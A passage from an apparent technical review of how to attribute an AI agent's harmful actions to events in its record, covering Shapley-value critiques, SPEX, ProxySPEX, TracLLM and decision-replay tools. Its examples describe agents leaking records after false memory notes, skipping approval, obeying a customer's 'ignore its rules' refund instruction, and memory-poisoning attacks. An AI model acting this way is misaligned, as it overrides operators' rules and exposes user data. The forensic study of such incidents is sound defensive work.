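When only a few events are suspected, an investigator can avoid much of this dispute by reporting each pair's interaction in every background, as in the table of *δ* values. This makes it easy to spot a pair whose interaction changes sign, which any average may hide because positive and negative values can cancel. With hundreds of events, there would be far too many values to compute or read, so it becomes hard to avoid choosing an index.

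### Symmetry and time

The memory note and the tool result get the same score under every index in the table, although the note came 80 steps earlier. That seems fair if the two were independent. But if the tool's database had copied the note, one might want to give the note all the credit that the two assurances share.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a proposal by Frye and colleagues that allows this. Asymmetric Shapley values drop the symmetry axiom and average only over orders that fit what is known about causes. If the note must come before the tool result, only the orders ABC, BAC and BCA remain, and the scores are 2/3 for A, 1/3 for B and 0 for C.

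Kumar and colleagues object that the results depend heavily on how much the analyst claims to know about causes. If an investigator insists on the full recorded order, only one order is left and the method becomes incremental scoring, which gave the standing instruction 0 because it came first. Pair scores can still show the instruction's part in the leak, even though it had no immediate effect. Using only the recorded order, the Shapley–Taylor procedure gives AB a score of 1, AC a score of 1 and BC a score of −1.

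### Efficiency and necessary events

When an action needs both X and Y, each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Deleting either would have prevented the whole harm, so an operator could reasonably say that each was fully responsible. But giving each a score of 1 would violate the efficiency axiom, because the scores would add up to 2 instead of 1.

Scoring groups helps because Shapley–Taylor with *k* = 2 gives the pair XY the entire score. But when the required group is larger than *k*, the index again splits the score, this time among that group's subsets of size *k*. If an action needs ten events, each of the 45 pairs gets 1/45, and an investigator looking only for high scores would probably ignore them all.

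Kumar and colleagues also argue that people don't explain things by dividing them into shares. Their example, borrowed from research on explanation, is a beetle that grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. This has the same structure as the support-agent case, with temperature as the standing instruction. According to the philosopher Peter Lipton, people prefer to cite the temperature because it was necessary and neither mutation was. Kumar and colleagues think splitting the result among the three factors conflicts with this preference. The Shapley values do at least rank the necessary factor first, at 2/3, but because they also average over histories that nobody asked about, they don't show that it was necessary.

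The efficiency axiom, which requires the scores to add up to a fixed total, makes sense for dividing a fixed cost, but there is no reason to impose it when the question is what would have prevented the incident.

### Linearity and blame

Linearity is the hardest axiom to interpret. It makes sense when *v* is an expected number of leaks, because one can score two leaks separately and add the results. Blame needn't be additive. If an operator learns of a false note after the first leak and leaves it in place, the operator seems more to blame for the second leak than for the first, and adding separate scores would miss the reason, which is that the operator knew about the note by then.

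Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls linearity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". The other two are dummy and symmetry, because the textbook treats efficiency as part of the definition. They also describe a rule that satisfies every axiom except linearity. It gives each event that never interacts with others a score equal to its own separate effect, and divides the rest equally among the remaining events. For the support agent, the instruction, the note and the tool result would each get 1/3. The Shapley value therefore ranks the instruction above the note and the tool result because of linearity, which almost nobody would choose as a principle for assigning blame.

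### Do the scores pick out relevant events?

Other critics compare the scores with logical explanations. A set of inputs explains a result if their values guarantee it whatever the other inputs are, and an input is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set with no unnecessary members. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for some yes-or-no functions, irrelevant inputs have higher Shapley values than relevant ones. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also finds cases in which a relevant input scores exactly 0.

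This can't happen when an investigator scores deletions with a yes-or-no *v* and adding events never makes the action less likely. The relevant events are then exactly the members of the minimal sufficient sets. Each of them has a positive Shapley value, and every other event has a value of 0.

When one event cancels another, Shapley values can give a nonzero score to an event that isn't relevant. For example, the later message exempting partners cancels the rule against sending records outside the company. With the exemption, the agent sends the table whether or not the rule is present, so only the exemption is relevant. But the Shapley values are −1/2 for the rule and 1/2 for the exemption. The rule's score is negative because the rule would have stopped the email if there had been no exemption.

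*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that such results arise because Shapley values count sets of inputs that an explanation should leave out. Here, that set would be the history with the rule but without the exemption. For an incident, though, this history is worth knowing about because it shows that the rule worked until someone made an exception. Still, the criticism shows that a nonzero score doesn't prove that an event helped produce the action.

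### One theorem, many value functions

The uniqueness theorem also gives no rule for choosing *v*. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that analysts define a missing input in different ways, which can produce very different Shapley values. They think this makes the claim of uniqueness meaningless. Under some definitions, even inputs that the model doesn't use get credit.

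Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the two ways of filling in a missing input. One approach estimates it from the inputs that remain, so an input the model doesn't use can get credit for helping to predict one it does. The other replaces it without regard to the rest, which can give the model combinations it would never normally see. They cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate illegally on real cases but behave fairly on these artificial ones, so the scores make them look fair. An agent that behaved well only in altered histories could mislead an investigator in the same way.

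Sundararajan and Najmi propose Baseline Shapley, which always replaces a missing input with a fixed, stated alternative and has its own uniqueness theorem. Deleting an event from a trajectory fits this approach because it replaces the event with empty text. The scores then explain the difference between how the agent acted with these events and how it would have acted without any of them.

Chen and Guo defend Baseline Shapley for language models that read financial text. They prove, for example, that if using a phrase in place of the alternative never lowers the output, whatever the rest of the text, the phrase never gets a negative score. In one of their tests, a model rated the sentiment of a sentence about a company's strong earnings at 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a neutral version at −0.04. The word "strong" received 0.95 of the difference. This result is reassuring where one word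 dominates, but the same guarantee holds for the memory note, whose positive score doesn't mean that deleting it would have helped.

### An impossibility theorem and what it covers

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether users can predict from scores how a model would respond to a change. It describes researchers who analyzed clinical trials and concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the results. The paper's theorem shows that such conclusions are not guaranteed to hold in general.

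In the theorem, a user wants to know how the output changes as one input varies within some range around its actual value. There are two possible answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls", and the user has to choose between them from the scores alone. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The scores add up to the total effect, and when a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP, the most common way of applying Shapley values to models, meets these conditions. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slope along a path from a baseline to the actual input.
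- The input varies continuously, and the baseline puts some weight on values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that follow either answer inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

The proof shows that one can fix a model's behaviour inside the range and adjust its behaviour elsewhere to give the score any value. Two models that respond in opposite ways can therefore have the same score. If a user relies on the score to choose between two answers, the success rate guaranteed when one is true and the rate guaranteed when the other is true add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

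This result covers the worst case, so it leaves open whether scores are informative about ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this question on eight standard datasets, with ten neural networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Simpler methods based only on small changes did much better on some of the tables of numerical data, but no method did well on images.

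The theorem doesn't apply directly to events that are either kept or deleted. Bilodeau and colleagues say their proof would extend to inputs with more than a few distinct values, but these events have only two. A similar problem still exists. Suppose a record has 153 events, and the agent acts if it sees one particular event or all 152 others. That event has a Shapley value of 152/153, yet deleting it from the full record changes nothing. When *v* lies between 0 and 1, only a score above 152/153 would guarantee that deleting an event from this record makes a difference.

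One reasonable reply to the theorem is to read a Shapley value as the expected change in *v* when an input joins a random set of the others, as *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) does. On that reading, the score of 152/153 is correct, and the mistake is to treat it as a prediction about one particular deletion. The same paper proposes a more local version, Neighbourhood SHAP. The theorem would not apply to such a method if its baseline stayed entirely within the range the user is asking about. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues more broadly that asking which method is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers, and that analysts should report their assumptions along with their scores.

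Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model about that. This can take many queries when the inputs are continuous. In their ten-input example, detecting a small effect more than 90 per cent of the time takes roughly 20,000. An event that is either in the record or not requires far fewer. To learn whether deleting the memory note would have prevented the email, an investigator needs only one edited history, re-run enough times to allow for chance. Testing whether the note and the tool result are redundant takes two more edited histories, one without the tool result and one without either.

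## Finding the interactions among hundreds of events

A record of 200 events contains 19,900 pairs, 1,313,400 triples and about 2.5 billion groups of five. An interaction index defines a score for every group but doesn't help an investigator find the few that matter. Searching for them is feasible only if the agent's behaviour has some structure to exploit, such as depending on only a few small groups. Researchers have built several search methods on assumptions like this, mostly to explain how language models classify reviews or answer questions about documents.

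### Rewriting the value function

SPEX, the method by Kang and colleagues, starts by writing the value function in its Fourier form:

*v*(*S*) = Σ (−1)ᵉ *F*(*T*).

Here *T* runs over all groups of events, including the empty one, and *e* is the number of events in *T* that the history *S* contains. A group's coefficient *F*(*T*) therefore counts positively when the history contains an even number of its events, and negatively when the number is odd. The coefficient itself is an average over all 2ⁿ histories, with the same signs:

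*F*(*T*) = Σ (−1)ᵉ *v*(*S*) / 2ⁿ.

The support agent has these coefficients:

| none | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/8 | −3/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 |

A group's Banzhaf score is its coefficient multiplied by −2 once for each event in the group, so A gets 3/4 and AB gets 1/2, as before. Other indices have slightly longer formulas. Each coefficient is an average, so unlike a Harsanyi dividend, it doesn't amplify errors in *v*.

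SPEX assumes that nearly all coefficients are close to zero (sparsity) and that the large ones belong to small groups (low degree). *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) provides some independent support for sparsity, reporting that only a small fraction of the interactions it measured in language models were relatively large.

However, long chains of necessary events don't fit these assumptions. If an action needs all of *k* events, every subset of those events has a coefficient of size 1/2ᵏ. Two necessary events produce four coefficients of size 1/4, which are easy to find. Ten produce 1,024 coefficients of about 0.001 each, although a single dividend would describe the same behaviour.

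### How SPEX chooses what to delete

SPEX gives each event a random label of *b* binary digits. A group's label is the digit-by-digit sum of its members' labels, with 1 + 1 = 0. SPEX then tests one history for each string of *b* digits. That history keeps an event if the number of positions where the event's label and the string both have a 1 is odd.

Suppose *b* is 2 and the labels are 01 for A, 10 for B and 11 for C. The four histories are then the empty one, {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B}. The support agent's values for these are 0, 1, 0 and 1. Their average, 1/2, is the sum of two coefficients, 3/8 for the empty group and 1/8 for ABC, because both groups have the label 00. Signal engineers call this mixing "aliasing". Adding and subtracting the same four values in other patterns gives the sums for the other three labels.

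SPEX uses shifts to separate coefficients that share a label. A shift reverses the status of chosen events in every history, deleting them where they were present and restoring them where they were absent. Shifting C changes the four histories to {C}, {A}, {B} and {A, B, C}, with values 0, 0, 0 and 1 and an average of 1/4. The coefficient of ABC changes sign because the group contains C, so this average is 3/8 − 1/8. Combining it with the unshifted average gives both coefficients.

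Kang and colleagues used *b* = 8, which gives 256 labels. With 200 events, an enormous number of groups share each label, but under the sparsity assumption few labels have more than one large coefficient. For example, if only A, B and C mattered, their eight coefficients would all have different labels 97 per cent of the time.

When a label has only one large coefficient, each shift shows whether the unknown group contains an odd number of the shifted events, because the sign flips only if it does. Shifting one event at a time would take 200 shifts to identify the group. SPEX needs only 40 because it takes its shifts from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. There are about 2.6 billion possible groups of up to five events, so identifying the right one requires at least 32 yes-or-no answers, even if every answer is correct.

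The spare questions allow decoding to tolerate some wrong answers, which arise when smaller coefficients with the same label change the sign. With the published settings, basic decoding is certain to work if the number of wrong answers plus the number of events in the group is at most five. For example, it is certain to identify a pair with up to three wrong answers, but a group of five only if every answer is right. Kang and colleagues also use a decoder that can sometimes correct more errors by taking account of how clear each answer was.

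SPEX subtracts each coefficient it finds from the measurements, which may leave another coefficient alone under its label. It repeats this until it finds nothing new. It uses three independent sets of labels, so groups that share a label in one set may have different labels in another. The coefficients it finds form the surrogate.

### Results on reviews and questions

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews rated by a small classifier, and on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and DROP, answered by a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require operations such as counting or sorting facts in a passage. The units were sentences for HotpotQA and words for DROP and the film reviews.

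The comparison included three methods that score single units (LIME, KernelSHAP and Banzhaf values) and three indices that enumerate all groups up to a chosen size (Faith-Banzhaf, Faith-Shap and Shapley–Taylor). For each text, the researchers drew 10,000 new random deletions and measured how much of the variance in the model's output each method explained.

| Text | SPEX | Best single-unit method | Best enumerating index |
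|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | too slow |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | too slow |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | too slow |

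Interactions clearly help to predict these models' outputs, and SPEX handles texts too long for enumeration. But it left 37 per cent of the variance unexplained on the longest HotpotQA texts, and simply enumerating pairs did slightly better on the medium-length ones.

In HotpotQA, human annotators also marked the sentences needed for each answer. For each method's ten strongest interactions, Kang and colleagues calculated the share of sentences that the annotators had marked. SPEX did better than Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf with groups of up to three, regardless of the number of deletions. In one text of 128 sentences, its strongest three-sentence interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

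That example is encouraging, but the measure mostly tests whether a method finds relevant sentences. A marked sentence listed alone scores as well as a correct group of three, and the annotations don't show whether the sentences were jointly necessary or redundant. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) count SPEX among the methods that struggle to meet parts of their proposed standard, which includes testing on at least dozens of varied tasks. Yu also co-authored SPEX.

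In one case study, an interaction found with the surrogate pointed to a change that reduced the actual model's errors. GPT-4o mini got an easy variant of the trolley problem wrong 92 per cent of the time, apparently because the variant resembled the famous version. SPEX found a strong interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with a synonym changed little, while replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero.

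### Fitting trees to the deletions

SPEX needs tens of thousands of readings, which takes a lot of compute with a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of readings about tenfold by adding a third assumption, called hierarchy, that when a large group has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too.

The method deletes random halves of the text and fits gradient-boosted trees to the model's responses. A decision tree predicts *v* by splitting the histories on one event at a time. For example, it might split them by whether A is present, then split those with A by whether B is present. Boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. A recursive calculation converts the trees into Fourier coefficients, and the method keeps the largest. About 200 were enough in the tests on film reviews and image captions.

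Trees suit hierarchical behaviour because they grow by choosing the single split that reduces the error most. The table shows why this works when two events are both necessary but not for a pure parity effect. In the parity case, suppose the agent starts with permission to share files outside the company, and two messages each tell it to reverse the current setting. It shares the files if it receives both messages or neither.

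| Group | Coefficient if the agent needs both A and B | Coefficient if it needs both or neither |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| A | −1/4 | 0 |
| B | −1/4 | 0 |
| AB | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the first case, every subset of AB has a coefficient as large as that of AB. A matters on average, so a tree can split on A and then on B. In the second case, neither message has any effect on average, so splitting on either one alone doesn't improve the tree's predictions. Boosted trees did poorly on artificial functions that Butler and colleagues built from ten parity groups of five inputs each, without the groups' subsets.

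This looks like a modest risk for agents, since pure parity is unusual. Redundant events and cancellation both meet the assumption. In the rule and exemption example, the coefficients for the rule, the exemption and the pair all have size 1/4.

Butler and colleagues checked for hierarchy in 20 samples from each of two tasks, rating film reviews and matching images with captions. They took the groups with the largest coefficients and removed one member at a time from each. More than 80 per cent of the resulting smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest. Neither task involved a model that writes text, so the finding may not carry over to an agent choosing its next action.

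In tests on four datasets, ProxySPEX explained roughly 15 to 25 per cent more of the models' behaviour than a linear formula fitted with LASSO. As the number of deletions grew, ProxySPEX kept improving after the linear formula had stopped. It cut the time needed about threefold for the reviews and fivefold for the captions, less than it cut the number of readings, partly because fitting the trees also takes time.

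### Reading exact indices from the trees

ProxySPEX gives the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model. ProxySHAP, by Thies and colleagues, corrects for this difference. Shapley and Banzhaf interaction scores satisfy the linearity axiom, so any such score of *v* equals the score of the trees plus the score of the difference between *v* and the trees. ProxySHAP computes the first score exactly, by going through the leaves of the trees, and estimates the second from the same deletions.

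The correction works well for single events but can make estimates for larger groups worse. For groups of up to *k* events, its variance can grow in proportion to *n*ᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of readings. With 200 events, *n*ᵏ⁻¹ is 200 for pairs and 40,000 for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 events, or when the number of readings is far above *n*ᵏ⁻¹. An investigator with 200 events and a few thousand readings should therefore leave it out when looking for triples.

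Across 54 datasets, including tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an older regression method. In many of the tests on tables, the model under study was made of boosted trees, which favours a surrogate of the same kind, but ProxySHAP also had lower errors on other models.

Two related methods save computation by computing only single-event Shapley values, which depend only on the Fourier coefficients of odd-sized groups. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses boosted trees to pick out important odd-sized groups, and *ShapleyOG* (2026) uses a different surrogate, also restricted to odd-sized groups. An investigator looking for interactions between pairs of events needs the coefficients of even-sized groups, which both methods leave out.

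### Narrowing the search by halves

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches for the *K* texts that contributed most to a model's output. It divides the material into blocks until there are more than *K*, estimates a Shapley value for each block, keeps the *K* highest-scoring blocks and splits each in half. It repeats the scoring and splitting until each block contains one text. With *K* = 5 and 200 events, the search starts with eight blocks of 25 and takes six rounds.

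The search provably works in two situations. In a unanimity game, the model produces the output exactly when all the relevant texts are present. In an existence game, any one of them is enough. In both games, a block's Shapley value is positive if it contains a relevant text and zero otherwise. There can't be more positive blocks than relevant texts, so if *K* is at least the number of relevant texts, the search never discards one.

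The guarantee doesn't cover mixtures of the two, such as the support agent's case, where the email requires A together with B or C. Suppose the record has 200 events, with A, B and C at positions 1, 40 and 120, and the investigator sets *K* to 3. The search starts with four blocks of 50. The first block contains both A and B, which is enough to produce the email. The block with C therefore scores zero, like the two blocks with nothing relevant. The search has to discard one of these three, and it may discard the one with C. Setting *K* to 5 avoids the problem here because A, B and C start in separate blocks, but an investigator wouldn't know in advance which setting was safe.

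Wang and colleagues also change the Shapley estimate by averaging only the largest 20 per cent of an event's contributions across random orders. They do this because a necessary event contributes nothing in orders where its partner comes later. For the support agent, this would raise the scores of B and C from 1/6 to 5/6 each, and A's from 2/3 to 1. The change makes B and C easier to find, but when measurements are noisy it can give irrelevant events positive scores, because it counts only their highest measured contributions.

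In one test, the researchers planted two texts that worked together. One said that Bob's favourite phrase was "No idea", and the other instructed the model to answer a particular question with Bob's favourite phrase. TracLLM found 95 per cent of these planted texts, compared with 14 per cent for a method that shows the model one text at a time. The second method can't detect combinations, so comparing TracLLM with ordinary Shapley values would have been more informative. When each planted instruction worked alone, the one-at-a-time method matched TracLLM on one dataset and took 4 seconds instead of 404.

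TracLLM returns a ranked list of texts and doesn't show how they combined. It can supply candidates in the support agent case, but an investigator would still have to find out that B and C were redundant.

### The cost for one long record

Suppose a record has 200 events of equal length and 100,000 tokens in total. With its published settings, SPEX needs 31,488 readings, which is roughly 3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log₂ 200. Each reading contains about half the events, or 50,000 tokens, for a total of about 1.6 billion tokens. Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX with between 2 and 8 times *n* log₂ *n* readings, where *n* is the number of events. For this record, that is about 3,060 to 12,230 readings.

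| Method | Readings | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula, 256 random deletions | 256 | 13 million |
| Leave-one-out | 201 | 20 million |
| TracLLM, *K* = 5 and 20 random orders | about 1,200 | about 22 million |
| ProxySPEX | 3,060–12,230 | 150–610 million |
| SPEX | about 29,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Deleting each event and each pair from the full record | 20,101 | 2 billion |

At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, SPEX would cost about $1,500 and ProxySPEX between $150 and $610. Either is affordable after a serious incident, but not for routine checks. SPEX fixes all its deletions in advance, so an investigator with enough computers could run them at the same time. TracLLM is cheap because its later rounds leave out discarded events, but its last round therefore tests histories with at most ten events.

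Caching saves little when events are deleted at random. Among 12,000 random histories, the closest match to any one of them typically agrees on only about the first 14 of 200 events, so caching reduces the total token count by about 7 per cent. Caching saves more when each pair of events is deleted in turn from the full record, because the first deletion comes a third of the way through on average. The total then drops to about 1.3 billion tokens, slightly fewer than SPEX uses. Deleting pairs measures each pair's interaction with all other events present, but it can't detect redundancy among three or more events.

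Caching is also useful when the suspected events come late. If they are all in the last 40,000 tokens, the model can read the first 60,000 once and then only about 20,000 more for each edited history. When an investigator re-runs the agent 100 times from each history, caching also lets the model read that history only once. But the agent still has to generate every new action, and even the smallest ProxySPEX budget would require 306,000 actions.

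These figures also depend on the investigator being able to obtain the probability of the recorded action. For closed models, Wang and colleagues instead compare the new output's wording with the original's, which is a rougher measure.

### How the search can go wrong

As with the linear formula, a random half of the events rarely includes every member of a large group of necessary events. A group of k events has one chance in 2ᵏ of appearing complete, so a group of ten would do so in about three of ProxySPEX's 3,060 histories. SPEX takes more readings, but that wouldn't help much because its published settings are designed for groups of up to about five.

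An investigator can reduce this problem by always keeping events that are obviously necessary, such as the user's request, and looking for interactions among the rest. Choosing deletions differently also helps. ProxySHAP first picks how many events to keep, with every number from 0 to 200 equally likely, and then picks which ones. All the events in a group of *k* then survive together in an average of one history out of *k* + 1, or one out of 11 for a group of ten. Histories still contain half the events on average, so they take about the same amount of compute.

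Histories with half their events missing are also unnatural. If 50 later events each refer back to a different earlier one, a random half of the record will contain, on average, 12 or 13 references to missing events. The surrogate may then partly describe how the agent handles damaged records. This is probably less of a problem for film reviews, because a reader can often tell whether a review is positive from a random half of its words.

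The number of possible groups also makes false discoveries likely. Suppose an investigator estimates each Fourier coefficient separately from 3,060 random histories, and the agent takes the harmful action in half of them. The standard error of each coefficient is about 0.009. Even if none of the 19,900 pairs interacted, the strongest apparent interaction would typically be about 0.15 in probability. For triples, it would be about 0.36. ProxySPEX reduces this risk by checking its trees on histories held back from the fitting, but the strongest group in a long list will still tend to look stronger than it is. Its score should come from histories that were not used to select it.

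For an investigator, though, the most serious problem is that a surrogate can fit well on average and still be wrong about the recorded run. If each of 200 events is kept with probability one half, 99.6 per cent of the resulting subsets contain between 80 and 120 events. The full history is far outside this range, and so are the histories an operator would ask about, which have only one or two events deleted.

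Suppose an agent leaks a file if its record contains either a certain instruction or all of ten other events. The formula "the agent leaks the file if the instruction is present" explains 99.8 per cent of the variance over random halves of the record, because the ten other events are rarely all kept. It also correctly predicts the leak in the full record. But it implies that deleting the instruction would have prevented the leak, when the other ten events would still have caused it.

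In published tests, Kang, Butler and their colleagues also used their surrogates to choose a few inputs to remove from the full text. On long texts, removing these inputs changed the model's output more than removing inputs chosen by single-unit methods. The surrogates therefore contain useful information about lightly edited texts, but a large effect from removing several inputs doesn't show that the surrogate identified the right combination.

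An investigator could instead delete each event with a probability of 10 per cent. A group of ten necessary events would then remain intact in 35 per cent of histories, and the histories would be much closer to the recorded one. But both members of a redundant pair would be missing from only 1 per cent of histories, or about 30 out of 3,060, and all three members of a redundant triple would be missing from only about three. Light deletion therefore makes it easier to find groups of necessary events but harder to find redundant ones. A sensible search would use several deletion rates and check the surrogate's accuracy separately on the lightly edited histories.

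### No tests on agent trajectories

None of the papers that introduced SPEX, ProxySPEX, ProxySHAP and TracLLM tested its method on agent trajectories. The closest is an experiment by Wang and colleagues with EHRAgent, an agent that works with health records. They gave the agent 50 stored memories, three of them malicious, and TracLLM found at least 98 per cent of the malicious ones. Removing the five highest-ranked memories reduced the attacks' success rate from 74–93 per cent to at most 7 per cent. But the memories were separate examples, so the experiment did not test TracLLM on a long sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results in which later events depend on earlier ones.

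Work on actual trajectories has mostly looked for single events rather than combinations. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) describes the methods of Qian and colleagues and Chen and colleagues as ranking events to identify a single primary one. Chen and colleagues call for methods that capture structured dependencies within a trajectory. The search methods above might do this, but their accuracy on reviews and encyclopedia questions is weak evidence of how often they would find the right combination in an agent's record.

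## Dividing responsibility among the agent's own earlier decisions

The memory note and the tool result reached the support agent from outside. But an agent also makes decisions during a run, and an investigator may want to know which of them led to the harm. Decisions are harder to score than inputs. An investigator can delete a note but can only replace a decision with a different one, because the agent has to do something at every step. Later decisions also depend on earlier ones, so a single replacement can change the rest of the run.

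### Redrawing one decision

Causal Agent Replay, the open-source tool by Shah, replaces a decision with whatever the same model chooses when asked again. It treats the run as a structural causal model with chance built in. At step *k*, the model draws an action given the history so far, and the environment returns a result. At the end, a function that the user supplies scores the outcome between 0 and 1. The tool offers five interventions:

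| Intervention | What changes at step *k* |
|---|---|
| Resample | The same model draws its action again in the same state |
| Action | The investigator forces a particular action |
| Observation | The investigator replaces the tool's result |
| Context | The investigator edits the history |
| Policy | A different model takes over from this step |

For each step, the tool keeps all earlier actions as recorded, resamples the decision, and runs the agent to the end of the task many times. It then compares the share of bad outcomes with the recorded run. Because resampling leaves the situation unchanged, the score measures how much the outcome depended on what the agent happened to decide at that step.

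In the original support-agent example, all these scores would be 0. Given the instruction, the note and the tool result, the agent always sends the table, so redrawing its decisions never prevents the leak. Scores near 0 at every step mean the agent would probably make the same decisions again, so the investigator should examine its inputs instead.

### The point of commitment

Suppose the support agent is less predictable. At step 60 it chooses which ticket to answer next, which does not affect the leak. At step 100 it decides whether to get a colleague's approval for the email, and it skips approval half the time. At step 121 it writes the email, and it always attaches the table if it skipped approval. In the recorded run, it skipped approval.

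| Decision redrawn | Leaks afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Step 60, choice of ticket | 50% | 0.5 |
| Step 100, skipping approval | 50% | 0.5 |
| Step 121, writing the email | 100% | 0 |

The choice of ticket at step 60 appears to matter as much as the approval at step 100, because rerunning the agent from step 60 also resamples the approval. Shah therefore looks for the latest decision whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, and calls it the point of commitment. Here it is step 100, the last point at which deciding again could have prevented the leak.

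The rule also needs a minimum effect size. Suppose the agent has a 2 per cent chance of leaving out the table even at step 121. With 20 continuations, an investigator will probably see no omissions and settle on step 100. With 1,000 continuations, there will be about 20, the interval will exclude zero, and the point of commitment will move to step 121.

### When two decisions both matter

A single point of commitment can't represent two decisions that caused the harm together, so Shah also estimates Shapley values for decisions. The value *v*(*S*) of a set of decisions *S* is the probability of a bad outcome when those decisions stay as recorded and the agent redraws the others. The tool adds decisions in random orders and pairs each order with its reverse to reduce noise. When a set comes up again, the tool reruns the agent, because reusing the old result would make the scores look more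 certain than they are.

Shah tested this on an artificial three-step model in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about 0 for the third. Their sum was 0.909, close to the exact total of 0.91. Shah gives the exact total as 1 − *q*², where *q* is the chance that a redrawn step goes wrong. So *q* was 0.3, and the exact value for each of the two steps is 0.455.

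The table below gives exact results for this model and for a variant in which either mistake alone is enough. In both, the two decisions are assumed to be independent.

| | Both mistakes needed | Either mistake enough |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of redrawing from the earlier decision | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Effect of redrawing from the later decision | 0.70 | 0 |
| Point of commitment | later decision | earlier decision |
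| Shapley value of each | 0.455 | 0.245 |
| Interaction | +0.49 | −0.49 |

The point of commitment, the decision at which the harm becomes certain, identifies only one of the two mistakes that mattered. If the harm requires both mistakes, the point of commitment is the later one, because the agent could still have avoided the harm at that decision. If either mistake is enough, it is the earlier one. Shapley values don't show how the two mistakes combined, but the interaction between them does, and an investigator can calculate it from the same runs.

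### Forcing a decision after its reason has gone

Shapley values cause a different problem when one decision carries out another. In Shah's main example, a customer's message tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent decides to comply, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. Shah calls it a category error to blame the tool call, which followed mechanically from the decision to comply.

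Yet the Shapley calculation would give the call half the credit. Suppose the agent decides to refund in half of all redraws and always acts on its decision. If the calculation keeps only the call as recorded, the refund goes out even when the agent has decided against it. So *v* is 0.5 when neither step is kept and 1 when either or both are, and each step gets 0.25. Redrawing one step at a time gives the decision 0.5 and the call 0, which is more sensible here. An investigator should therefore check whether a later step makes sense without the earlier one before dividing credit between them.

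Shah's evidence comes from two artificial three-step models. In one of them, the point-of-commitment rule correctly found a single decisive step. The demonstrations use simulated tools, and the method has no results from real incidents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) add in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that Shah does not report how often a replay reproduces the recorded actions, and reports no comparison between a restored run and the live one.

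Their own experiment shows why such a comparison is useful. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and continued from each with a fixed script instead of a model. Copies restored from the same state always matched each other, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence, and restoring it removed every difference. The final grade was the same throughout, so the differences may often be harmless, but because the experiment used a fixed script, it couldn't show how a language model would have reacted to them.

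### Other replacements for a decision

Redrawing shows what the same agent would probably have done, while other methods test whether a better decision was available. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write three corrected versions of each step, and counts the step as responsible if any of them turns failure into success. It reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7 per cent). However, it fully re-executed only the coding tasks, which account for 201 of the repairs. For the mathematics and search tasks, it relied on a prediction of whether the repaired run would succeed.

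In *Who is Responsible?*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replace recorded decisions with the safest possible ones. They study multi-vehicle road accidents in a driving simulator, using three scenarios from the US road-safety agency. At one moment, some vehicles switch to the safest action while the others act as recorded. From then on, every vehicle drives as safely as possible. The method then uses Shapley values to divide responsibility for the remaining risk of a collision.

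In the support-agent example, this approach would assign no responsibility to skipping approval at step 100, because a perfectly safe agent would still have withheld the table at step 121. Redrawing points to step 100 because the actual agent would not have withheld it. The safest-action standard is useful for deciding whether anyone still had a duty and an opportunity to prevent the harm, while redrawing is better for finding where this agent needed a safeguard.

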